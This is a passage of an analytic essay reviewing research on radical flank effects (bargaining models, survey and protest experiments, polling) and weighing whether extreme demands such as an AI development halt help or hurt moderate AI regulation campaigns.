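*Mutual Party Extremism* (Welch, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that bet. It presents a mathematical model of elections in which two party primaries are followed by a general election. In the model, a party can keep running extreme candidates only if the other party's are extreme too. A tiny increase in polarisation among voters on the more moderate side can push candidates on both sides to extremes. The parallel is loose, because campaigners, unlike candidates, don't have to win a general election. But the model suggests that the two ends of a political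 scale may not move independently.

Alternatively, opponents can raise the flank's weight by persuading the public that moderates and radicals are the same people. Simpson and colleagues expect this to weaken a positive radical flank effect and perhaps reverse it. The tactic works best when the claim is partly true. In the animal rights movement, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) negotiates with restaurant chains, while the Animal Liberation Front is far more extreme. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, report that critics have suggested in congressional hearings that PETA supported a periodical affiliated with the Front and paid the legal fees of a bomber linked to the Front. AI safety groups have also given opponents evidence of ties, all of them lawful, by sharing a funder and signing joint declarations.

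### Asking for too much and then retreating

Campaigners sometimes defend extreme demands by citing the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, accepts the refusal, and then makes a smaller one. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975. According to a summary by JoVE, a publisher of science education videos, people who refused to commit to two years of community service were more likely to agree to one afternoon of volunteering than people asked only for the afternoon.

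The finding held up when researchers repeated the experiment nearly half a century later. They describe almost exactly the same pattern in the Society for Personality and Social Psychology article *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*. FORRT's database entry *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* lists that 2021 repeat as the only replication on record and classes it as successful.

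The technique is hard to apply to social movements because it depends on who makes the requests. JoVE notes that the same person had to make both, so that the smaller one looked like a concession and the person who had just said no felt some obligation to give way in return. The replication also supported this explanation. If contrast alone produced the effect, the smaller request should have worked just as well coming from a second person, because an afternoon is still short next to two years.

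When PauseAI asks for a halt and another organisation asks for incident reporting, neither has made a concession, so the legislator has none to reciprocate. A senator who introduced a ban, lost, and then offered a licensing law instead would come closer to the original experiment. So would the Future of Life Institute, but only if it withdrew its call for a prohibition when it asked for ordinary safety rules.

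Legislators also deal with the same campaigners repeatedly. *The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes an experiment in which sellers negotiated twice. Those who noticed the other side using the technique in the first negotiation made more demanding opening offers in the second, and did better. They also trusted their counterpart less and were more likely to choose a new partner for a later project. An organisation that openly says it is demanding a ban to shift the window is likewise telling legislators that its demand is a tactic.

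### Bargaining

Contrast works by changing what people think of the moderates, but bargaining can work even if nobody's opinion changes, because an authority or company may make concessions to the moderates to avoid dealing with the radicals.

Baron and colleagues set this out in a model with two companies and two activist groups. A cooperative group will endorse one company, and the endorsement is worth $r$ to it. A confrontational group then attacks the other company and does harm worth $h$. Each company offers the cooperative group concessions costing $x$. A company that wins the endorsement ends up with $r - x$, and one that loses it ends up with $-h$. It is therefore worth offering anything up to the point where the two are equal:

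$$r - x = -h, \quad \text{so} \quad x = r + h$$

Competition between the companies pushes their offers up to that level, as long as neither expects the cooperative group to favour one of them. Each extra dollar of threatened harm brings the cooperative group another dollar of concessions, even though it has made no threats itself.

The researchers then assigned people online to the four roles, in a story about internet privacy, and collected 837 usable responses. The endorsement was worth $20 and the threatened harm was $30, $45 or $52, so the model without favouritism predicted offers of $50, $65 and $72. Average offers were $8 to $14 lower than predicted but rose with the threat. Players' views of how extreme the activist groups were had little effect on the competition for the endorsement, which fits the idea that fear of the threatened harm drove it.

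An extreme demand gives moderates bargaining power only if the radical flank can harm its opponents. A halt threatens AI companies only to the extent that it might become law, which looked unlikely in September 2026, so the demand alone gave moderates little to bargain with. An accident could change that quickly, and companies might then offer testing rules to head off something stricter.

Conceding to the moderates must also relieve some of the pressure on a company. Baron and colleagues write that Walmart's work with the Environmental Defense Fund may have led some confrontational environmentalists to back off, but unions kept up their own campaign against the company. McDonald's was still working with PETA in 2004 when the Animal Rights Militia, an extremist group, attacked two of its restaurants in California. A transparency law would hardly satisfy MIRI, which wants an international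 halt, but companies might still think the law worth accepting if it reduced public interest in a halt.

Officials also need room to concede. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, a study of stakeholder opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, found that the radical flank effect was stronger where regulators had a lot of discretion and reversed where they had little. One plausible reason is that a regulator with discretion can respond to pressure by imposing conditions, while one bound by fixed rules has nothing to offer. Until Congress passes an AI law, federal regulators have few powers over frontier models that they could use to make concessions, so pressure would have to work on legislators.

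### Countermobilisation

Companies in Baron and colleagues' model can pay the cooperative group or give in to the confrontational one, but they cannot fight back. In politics, opponents can fight back by organising, or organising harder, in response to a demand. This is called countermobilisation.

An extreme demand can hurt a moderate one by convincing people that they have something serious to lose. A firm facing a reporting duty may leave the matter to its compliance staff, but if it faces a "corporate death penalty," it has reason to hire lobbyists, fund candidates and join an industry coalition. Once the coalition exists, it can oppose the reporting duty too at little extra cost. The moderates then face a better-funded opponent than if they had made their demand alone.

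Organising by opponents counts as a negative radical flank effect only if the extreme demand caused it and the moderate demand alone would not have. Industries often oppose even mild rules, and may call them radical whatever anyone else is asking for. The new opposition must also target the moderates. A coalition formed to stop a ban might instead endorse reporting rules as a respectable alternative, in which case the moderates gain through bargaining.

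Whether a radical flank helps or hurts a moderate demand may depend on how strong the flank is. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on groups that use extreme means, argues that a weak flank makes the movement's centre look moderate, while a strong one is more likely to provoke a backlash and damage the movement's credibility. This seems to conflict with the bargaining model, in which a stronger threat always brings a better offer. Both could be right if threats help only up to the point where opponents would rather fight than concede. The paper's examples include Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, so it is weak evidence about a lawful campaign for an extreme policy.

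### Attention, members and money

An extreme demand can also help by making news. A senator who proposes prison terms for building an AI system will get on television more easily than one who proposes a reporting deadline. If coverage leads more voters to ask what Congress is doing about AI, legislators may want to pass something, and a moderate bill is easier to pass. This can happen even if no one finds the moderate bill milder than before. Brendan Steinhauser's mixed reaction to the Sanders–Casar bill fits this pattern.

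Attention helps a moderate demand only if it focuses people on the issue and there is a moderate bill for them to support. Chenoweth and Schock cite the political scientist Omar Wasow's finding that, in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, nonviolent protest led people to name civil rights as the country's priority, while violent protest led them to name law and order. They also criticise studies that count funding and attention as success, since a movement can gain both and still fail to win the policy it wants.

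Competition for supporters can hurt the moderates. The people most worried about AI are likely to be the best volunteers and the most generous donors, and they may decide that a group asking for audits isn't serious. The moderate group then shrinks or makes stronger demands to keep them. This assumes that supporters choose one group over another. If calls for a halt bring in new people and donors, the moderates may gain some of them. Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations received more money as radical Black groups emerged.

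Moderates may choose to give money to radicals. In Baron and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of the people playing the cooperative group contributed to the confrontational one. A first $10 raised the threatened harm from $30 to $45, which raised the amount the cooperative group could hope to extract by the same $15. A second $10 raised it by only $7, less than the cooperative group gave. But the confrontational group would also extract $7 more from its own target, so a donor who cared about both groups' results would gain $14 for $10. Such payments also give opponents the kind of link that critics used against PETA.

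### Gupta's game

The political scientist Devashree Gupta combined several of these possibilities in a game-theoretic model in a 2002 paper on regional nationalist movements. Moderates first choose whether to distance themselves clearly from the radicals, and the authorities then choose whether to make concessions. If the authorities refuse, the result depends on whether they are strong enough to withstand the movement.

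| Moderates' choice | Authorities' response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance themselves | Concede | Moderates gain, radicals lose |
| Distance themselves | Refuse, and are strong | The whole movement loses |
| Distance themselves | Refuse, and are weak | Radicals gain, moderates lose |
| Stay associated | Concede | The whole movement gains |
| Stay associated | Refuse, and are strong | The whole movement loses |
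| Stay associated | Refuse, and are weak | The whole movement gains |

Gupta uses "positive radical flank effect" only for cases where moderates gain and radicals lose, and "negative radical flank effect" only for the opposite. Results that help or harm the entire movement are separate categories. A poll that measured support only for moderates could not distinguish a positive flank effect from a gain for the whole movement.

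For a given response by the authorities, moderates never do better by distancing themselves from the radicals, counting only whether they gain or lose. If the authorities concede, moderates gain either way, and if strong authorities refuse, moderates lose either way. If weak authorities refuse, moderates who stayed associated with the radicals share in the movement's victory, while those who distanced themselves lose out to the radicals.

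The argument for distancing must therefore be that it changes what the authorities do. A government that would accept licensing but never a halt cannot make a deal with a united movement that insists on both. If the moderates make clear that licensing would satisfy them, a deal becomes possible. Distancing also makes contrast more likely, because it encourages the audience to put the moderates in a different category from the radicals. Chenoweth and Schock give the example of the Texas women's movement, and *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) covers it in detail. Moderates publicly distanced themselves from radicals while campaigning for an equal rights amendment to the state constitution, and this helped them appeal to the political elite.

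How far moderates need to distance themselves from radicals may depend on whether the problem is the radicals' demands or their tactics. Research by the sociologist Deana Rohlinger on the American anti-abortion movement, cited by Chenoweth and Schock, found that moderate organisations could benefit from other groups' more extreme rhetoric but had to distance themselves once those groups used violence. PauseAI could reject Stop AI's lawbreaking without giving up its call for a pause. Groups that want licensing face a harder choice about whether to reject the call for a halt, since some of their members and donors agree with it.

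## Do extreme demands by themselves raise support for moderate ones?

Researchers have tested this in two ways, with different results. When survey respondents see an extreme policy listed beside a milder one, more of them prefer the milder one. When people read about an activist group that makes extreme demands but uses peaceful tactics, their support for a more moderate group barely changes. Neither set of experiments was about AI.

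Advocates often miss the difference between radical actions and radical demands. A forum post, *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, calls it "well-documented" that radical activists make moderate positions look reasonable, and suggests that anyone who wants a sensible idea accepted can support a more radical one. But this is advice about demands, and much of the evidence about activists concerns their actions.

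### An extreme option on the list

Six American survey experiments from 2017 tested the Daily Kos writer's advice, drawn from the Overton window, that arguing for extreme positions makes one's real aims look moderate. Every respondent saw two mainstream policies on an issue, one moderately liberal and one moderately conservative. Some also saw an extreme liberal policy or an extreme conservative one, and in the last two experiments some saw both. All respondents rated how liberal or conservative each policy was and said which they preferred. The analysis compared only the two mainstream policies, because full rankings from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

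An extreme policy made the mainstream policy on its own side look more centrist, and support for that mainstream policy rose. In the first four experiments, respondents also placed themselves on the same scale as the policies, and there was no sign that their own positions had moved, so the gain in support came from the contrast with the extreme policy rather than from persuasion.

The result makes sense if people prefer whichever policy seems closer to their own position. On the invented 0-to-10 scale, a voluntary code of conduct is at 1 and licensing is at 6, so voters above the midpoint of 3.5 prefer licensing. If a call for a halt makes licensing look like a 5, the midpoint drops to 3, and voters between 3 and 3.5 switch to licensing although their own positions haven't changed. If licensing seems to move by $d$ points, the midpoint moves by $d/2$.

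Contrast wins over only lukewarm voters near the line between the code and licensing. A voter at 2 still prefers the code, and a voter at 8 already preferred licensing. The 2017 research would therefore predict no effect in a sample made up entirely of people with extreme views. Contrast may even make the most worried voters less keen on licensing, since to the voter at 8 it now looks three points too weak instead of two.

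The researcher ran three smaller studies instead of one large one to check that the result didn't depend on one set of issues or one sample. The size of the effect differed between samples. Some respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. These samples included too many liberals, and their members may also have read the questions more carefully than other respondents. The data can't show which of these explains the difference. If careful reading does, the effect will be weaker among voters who half-hear an item on the news.

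*The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions* (2017) found the same shift in how people see politicians. In three survey experiments in Israel, voters saw a candidate or party as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared next to it on the ideological spectrum. That supports the first half of the argument, about appearances, but a candidate can look more centrist without winning more votes.

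Questionnaires also leave out the person making the demand, whom voters judge along with the policy. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* (2024), based on experiments with 2,006 Americans and 1,999 Israelis, found that people disapprove of politicians who take extreme positions. They reacted separately to a politician's positions and style of communication, which suggests that a polite manner doesn't excuse an extreme position. But Bilgin and Destan (2024) found in an experiment with a representative Turkish sample that extreme promises can increase a candidate's vote share by making voters care more about the issue.

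### Radical demands and radical tactics, varied separately

The experiments by Simpson and colleagues are the best evidence on extreme demands made by a group, because they varied the group's demands and its tactics independently. The 2,772 American participants each read about one activist group, answered questions about it, and then read about a second, moderate group. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, so any difference in its ratings must come from what participants had read about the first group.

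The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. In the moderate version, the first group wanted better conditions on factory farms and encouraged people to eat less meat, while in the radical version it wanted to end all human consumption of animals. Its moderate tactics were peaceful demonstrations and teach-ins. Its radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks in blood and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers. The moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, held demonstrations to raise awareness of how farms treat animals.

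The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, including predictions in both directions. The first group, Climate Action Today, wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, educated the public, lobbied governments and ran local training programmes.

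Radical demands sharply reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 on a 7-point scale. Radical tactics lowered it by about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99. Both also had strong negative effects in the climate experiment.

The moderate group's ratings depended mainly on the first group's tactics. These are the average levels of support for the moderate group:

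| First group's demands | First group's tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

In the climate experiment, radical demands had no statistically significant effect on any rating of the moderate group, whereas radical tactics raised support for it from 69.31 to 73.15. The P value for the effect of demands on support was 0.707, meaning that a difference at least as large would turn up about 71% of the time even if radical demands did nothing. Radical demands also had no significant effect on support in the animal rights experiment (P = 0.717), but they increased identification with the moderate group (P = 0.011) and affected how widely participants thought others supported its agenda (P = 0.002).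 Neither result appeared again in the climate experiment, so they may be chance findings among many comparisons.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public gives more weight to a group's actions than to its words. This is plausible, since a mission statement, unlike a thrown bottle, is written to present the group, but the experiments didn't test it.

### The case closest to a campaign for an AI halt

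A lawful campaign for a halt combines radical demands with moderate tactics. In the climate experiment, people who first read about a group of this kind gave the moderate group 70.19 points, 1.75 more than the 68.44 given by people who read about a group with moderate demands and moderate tactics.

That gain is small, and the experiment had too few readers to measure it precisely. If the four versions had equal numbers of readers, about 414 each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±3.8 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5.5. That range includes both zero and 3.84, the gain from radical tactics. An experiment with groups of this size has only about an even chance of detecting a real effect of 3.84 points.

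Comparing everyone who read about radical demands with everyone who read about moderate ones, whatever the tactics, gives a difference of 0.5 points, with a margin of about ±2.7. This does exclude an effect as large as that of tactics. But half of these people had just read about activists throwing stones, so they may hardly have noticed whether the deadline was one year or fifteen.

The animal rights experiment hints that radical demands can help a moderate group if tactics are peaceful. In that case, they raised support for the group by 0.22 points, almost as much as the 0.24-point average gain from radical tactics. With radical tactics, radical demands lowered support by 0.15 points. The test for whether the effect of demands depended on tactics narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.064). The 0.22-point gain has a margin of error of about ±0.29, so the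 true effect could be zero.

Converted to standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and weighted by sample size, the two peaceful comparisons give an average gain of about 0.09, with a 95% range from roughly −0.02 to 0.19. Radical tactics had an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. This suggests that peaceful radical demands probably don't do the moderate group much harm in this setting and may help it a little. The experiments can't show that demands have no effect.

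The evidence against a contrast effect is stronger for how radical the moderate group seemed. In the climate experiment, participants rated the radicalness of the moderate group's agenda at 22.87 out of 100 after reading about peaceful campaigners for a one-year deadline, and at 23.42 after reading about a 15-year deadline. Radical tactics had a larger effect, lowering the average rating from 23.15 to 19.05.

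### Why the results differ

The 2017 experiments measured support for a policy, while Simpson and colleagues measured support for a group. After hearing about a halt, a voter may decide that licensing is a sensible middle way without feeling any warmer towards the people who campaign for it. Conversely, in both of the group experiments, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group but not for the wider cause, such as eating less meat. A radical flank could therefore raise support for a moderate organisation without raising support for its bill.

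The experiments also differed in how easily participants could compare the moderate option with the extreme one. In the 2017 experiments, the extreme and mainstream policies were competing answers to the same question, so respondents could easily place them on one scale. In the climate experiment, Global Warming Warning set no deadline for fossil fuels, so participants could compare the first group's one-year deadline only with a programme of education and lobbying. If comparison on a shared scale drives the effect, the climate experiment was poorly suited to detecting it. An AI audit bill and a ban on superintelligence are closer to the 2017 case, since both are laws that govern the same companies.

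The radical demands in the group experiments were also less extreme than the radical tactics. On the climate experiment's 100-point scale, readers rated the radical demands 26 points more radical than the moderate demands, and the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate tactics. If the benefit to the moderate group rises in proportion to that gap, the 3.84-point effect of tactics implies an effect of about 2.2 points for demands, which is within the margin of error of what the experiment found. Tactics may therefore have seemed more effective than demands partly because they were more extreme.

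The group experiments also had no condition without the first group. Every participant read about two groups, the first of which was either radical or moderate. Campaigners in the AI debate want to know how a world with calls for a halt compares with one without them. A second moderate group could itself raise support, for example by making the cause look popular, and the design would then understate what a radical group adds compared with no group at all.

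Any loss of support for groups that make extreme demands may also affect moderates, because the public may not separate the groups as neatly as the experimenters did. Good Authority, a political science site, reported a survey in which respondents were about equally supportive of American protests whether they were described as protests against police brutality or as Black Lives Matter protests. Support fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents when the survey described the protests as being about defunding the police, although majorities of Black respondents supported them under every description. The survey didn't measure a radical flank effect, since it didn't ask about a separate moderate group, but it does show that an extreme demand can reduce support for protesters who may not share it when their protests are described as being about that demand.

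The 2017 experiments have the same timing problem as the group experiments, since people saw the extreme and moderate options close together. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a later German study of real news coverage of disruptive protest, found that most effects on support for a moderate group faded over longer periods. Nobody has yet checked whether the effect of an extreme demand in a questionnaire lasts even a week.

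### What surveys show about AI

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear a demand for an AI halt and then measured their support for moderate regulation. Newer experiments have mostly focused on climate protest and tactics. *Do Words Matter* (2026), for example, is about how the tone of news coverage affects people's response to activists' behaviour.

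The closest evidence is a poll. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, who chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

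The fall in support for standards from 78% to 66% between the first two rows doesn't show that talk of a ban hurts moderate regulation. The second row compares standards with a different alternative, a ban, which attracts people who want something stronger but would presumably still take standards over nothing. To detect a flank effect, the poll would have needed to offer everyone the same choice between standards and no regulation, after mentioning a ban to only half of them.

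The poll did find that offering a moderate option reduces support for an extreme one. 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with safety and transparency requirements. A ban can therefore look popular mainly because the alternative is worse.

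Only 8% of voters preferred no regulation to mandatory standards, so contrast with extreme demands can win over few people on that question. Contrast might matter most where voters are less settled, as on licensing or national-security testing by the federal government, which 59% supported and 23% opposed.

It is also unclear whether the public finds the maximal demand extreme. In the poll, only 21% of voters chose a temporary ban, lasting until research proved the systems safe, over standards. Yet 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement asks for. A demand with that much support can't easily make other demands look moderate by comparison, though a permanent ban with prison terms might, because it goes well beyond what most voters have agreed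 to.

Opinions about AI itself probably affect the response too. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity much more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, while the left-right divide over government regulation was modest. So a flank effect may vary more with how worried people already are about AI than with their party. The finding also suggests that a halt demand could raise support for testing by making people more worried, without any contrast effect. A study that measured only support for testing could not distinguish between these two explanations.

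### The missing experiment

A good test would borrow the structure of the experiments by Simpson and colleagues and fix the features that make their results hard to apply to AI. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read one of four short news reports:

- a report that has nothing to do with AI regulation
- a report on a group that wants AI companies to publish safety plans
- a report on a group that wants a halt to frontier AI and presses for it by lobbying and peaceful marches
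- a report on the same group, with the same demand, whose members blockade company offices

Everyone would then read the same description of a bill requiring independent testing of frontier models and of a moderate organisation that supports it. The description should name the bill's actual requirements, so that readers can place it on the same scale as a halt. Participants would rate the bill and the organisation separately from 0 to 100, since existing research suggests the two ratings can diverge. They would also rate how extreme each one seemed, to test the contrast explanation directly.

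The experiment should measure people's worry about AI before and after they read the report. It should also ask whether they support the halt itself, to see if it persuaded any of them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) already has questions for this, with 7-point ratings of statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Persuasion is the likelier explanation if support for a halt and for testing rise together, while contrast is likelier if only support for testing rises and participants see the bill as milder.

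The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's ratings, which was about 27.8 in the climate experiment. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

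| True effect on support | Why this size | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.84 points | The effect of radical tactics in the climate experiment | About 820 |
| 2.2 points | The tactics effect, scaled down to the milder shock of the demands | About 2,500 |
| 1.75 points | The difference between the peaceful groups in the climate experiment | About 4,000 |

The smallest useful version of this experiment would need about 3,300 people in four groups of 820, more than the two existing group experiments combined. It could test whether a halt demand raises support for moderates as much as radical tactics do. It could not establish that a halt demand has no effect, because an estimate of zero would still have a margin of error of about ±2.7 points. Establishing that convincingly would take closer to 16,000 people.

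Half of the participants should rate the bill immediately and the other half two weeks later, to test whether contrast turns into guilt by association as people forget the details. This would raise the cost, because it doubles the number of groups and researchers would have to recruit extra people to make up for those who don't return. A version in which an opponent of regulation tells readers that the two groups are the same would test the tactic that Simpson and colleagues expect to weaken or reverse the benefit.

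The longer researchers wait to run the experiment, the harder it will be to interpret. Many Americans have already heard about the Sanders–Casar bill, so participants who read nothing about a halt may still have one in mind when they rate the testing bill. This would shrink any difference between the groups. Researchers could ask participants at the end what they had already heard, and separately analyze those who hadn't heard of the idea. But those people probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as how closely they follow the news.

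Even a perfect version of the study would be about voters, but legislators and their staff decide which AI bills advance, and they know far more than voters do about who is asking for what. Congress has only 535 voting members, too few for an experiment of this size.

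## Do disruptive and violent tactics help or hurt moderate groups?

Disruptive and violent tactics usually reduce support for the group that uses them. Their effect on moderate groups is much less certain. Some researchers found that moderates gain, and others found no change. A riot in Barcelona reduced support for a largely peaceful movement by about 12 percentage points. Nearly all of this research concerns climate and other movements, not AI.

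Disruption stops people from going about their business, as when protesters block a motorway, while violence hurts or threatens people. Some researchers also count damage to property as violence. A study of one is weak evidence about the effects of the other. Among AI campaigners, blockading an office would be disruption, while the attack on Altman's home was violence.

### The activist's dilemma

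Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied disruptive and violent tactics together in *The activist's dilemma* (2020). They defined extreme protest actions as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. In six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme actions, such as vandalism or blocking highways. In five of the six, they also supported the movement's central cause less. The researchers attribute this to observers seeing such actions as immoral, feeling less emotional connection to the activists, and so identifying with them less.

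People who shared the activists' politics reacted in much the same way. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives cooled towards anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals towards protesters who blocked the road to a Trump campaign event. Activists seem not to expect this. The researchers surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. They generally believed it would increase public support.

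Disruptive tactics are good at attracting attention and putting pressure on institutions, but they may make campaigners less popular.

James Ozden, who worked on protest research at Social Change Lab, thinks the experiments leave out half of the trade-off, which is how many people a protest reaches. As a summary titled *Feinberg et al., 2020* presents the argument, an experimenter makes sure every participant reads about the protest, whether it is moderate or extreme, but in real life far more people hear about the extreme one. Suppose a march reaches 1 million people and raises support among them by 2 percentage points, which adds 20,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches 20 million people and raises support by only half a point would add 100,000.

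A blockade's wider reach helps only if the blockade increases support, on average, among the people it reaches. If it lowers support by half a percentage point, the extra reach loses 100,000 supporters. Comparing extreme protests with moderate ones can't show whether a blockade increases support, because an extreme protest can be less persuasive than a moderate one and still be better than no protest. To measure that effect, researchers need a control group that sees no protest.

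The best evidence from a study with a control condition is a preregistered French experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, with a representative sample of 8,001 people. It compared a control condition with four protests that differed in extremity: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, and damage to infrastructure. People who encountered extreme actions in the survey supported the activists less than people in the control condition did. They were also less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger when the action was more extreme.

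The researchers also looked for a positive radical flank effect and found no evidence that extreme tactics raised support for a more moderate climate group. The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. If the five conditions were of equal size, each had about 1,600 people, and a comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about ±0.07 standard deviations. That gives about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, the size of the effect radical tactics had in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. The main weakness is that participants read about a protest in a survey rather than seeing weeks of news about it, so the result doesn't rule out gains from sustained attention.

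### Friends of the Earth and the M25 blockade

Social Change Lab tried to measure a flank effect during a real campaign. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, spent the week of 7 November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

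The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth, an established environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support for the group and identification with it tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more. For each extra point of awareness, support rose by an extra 0.09 points and identification by 0.14.

These effects are small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so even if the link between awareness and support is entirely causal, it would account for a rise in support of only about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09), or about a third of the 0.06-point increase.

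There was also no control group, since the whole country could see the news. The COP27 climate summit opened the day before the blockade began and ran until 18 November. Social Change Lab attributes the general rise in support for climate policies to the summit, but argues that the summit can't easily explain the link between Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. If awareness of Just Stop Oil were just a sign of interest in the summit, it should have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it didn't. This argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out every alternative. For example, people who followed the news more closely that fortnight may have heard more about both organisations and liked the more moderate one.

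The awareness measure is doubtful. After the campaign, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but around 60% also claimed to have heard of an organisation the researchers had made up. A fixed habit of saying yes would cancel out, because the researchers compared each person's answers over time. But the first survey may have made some names familiar by the second. It also introduced the radical and moderate groups one after the other, which the researchers acknowledge may have sharpened the contrast.

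Rising awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. But Social Change Lab found a change in willingness to act after Just Stop Oil's April 2022 campaign, which targeted oil depots. Its researchers suspect that the public sees disruption aimed at the oil industry as more legitimate than disruption aimed at drivers. If they are right, blocking the entrance to an AI company's data centre could have a different effect from blocking a commuter road.

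### A violent flank and a failed replication

Friends of the Earth may have benefited from a disruptive flank. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a violent one. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. Depending on the version, both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or one was peaceful and the other violent. The description of the peaceful group used the same wording each time, so any change in its ratings came from the group it was paired with.

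In the first experiment, 485 British participants read about students who wanted more environmentally friendly food at university events. In the violent version, one group harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a 7-point scale when the other group was violent, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. The presence of a peaceful group did not significantly reduce support for the violent group.

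A second experiment, with 455 Americans, produced almost the reverse. The activists wanted a ban on fracking, and the violent ones rioted and destroyed company property. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could easily be chance (P = 0.156). Support for the violent group was lower beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70).

Dasch and colleagues mention that in the American article the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, while in the British article they had no shared past. This might matter because a common origin could make readers hold the radicals' behaviour against the moderates and reduce the gain. PauseAI and Stop AI have such a history. But the experiments also differed in country, cause and type of violence, so the effect of a shared past is only a guess.

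In the British experiment, readers identified more with the peaceful group and supported it more when the other group was violent, even though they rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme (2.32 against 2.08). The gain probably didn't come from the peaceful group looking milder by comparison, which is the explanation many campaigners have in mind. Feeling that the peaceful activists were people like themselves seems to have mattered more.

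In December 2025, a Stanford student tried to repeat the British experiment in *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025). Kane recruited 130 people, kept 127, and found practically no difference in support for the peaceful group (0.03 standard deviations, P = 0.86). Participants did recognise the violent group as radical and violent, so the article had worked as intended.

Kane's sample was small. It gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but the estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.35. The result counts against a gain of 0.50 but is compatible with a modest one, such as the 0.16 in the American experiment. Kane's participants were American, while those in the original study were British, and they were less conservative (27% against 48%). By chance, the people who read about two peaceful groups were more likely to have a degree.

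Across the two original experiments and the replication, moderates gained about 0.28 standard deviations on average, weighting each study by its size. The three results differ by more than chance would usually produce (P ≈ 0.03), so the average is a poor prediction for any particular movement.

### Riots in Barcelona and protests over police violence

Experiments with invented articles leave out most of what happens around real violence, including police action, arrests and arguments over who started it. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019), in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, studied a real riot. They happened to be running a face-to-face survey of 1,500 people in Barcelona in May 2016 when police evicted squatters from a former bank, and several nights of rioting followed. The squat had links to the 15M, a popular and overwhelmingly nonviolent movement against austerity that had begun in 2011.

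Before the riots, 65% of those who gave an answer supported the 15M, compared with 55% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the people interviewed before and after, the fall was about 12 percentage points. It was largest in the district where the riots took place. Support for unrelated movements didn't change, so a general loss of support for protest is unlikely to explain the fall.

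The loss depended heavily on how people already felt about the movement, which the researchers estimated from past votes:

| Type of voter | Change in support for the 15M |
|---|---|
| Core supporters | −6.8 points |
| Weak supporters | −15.5 points |
| Opponents | −13 points |
| Non-aligned | −15.5 points |

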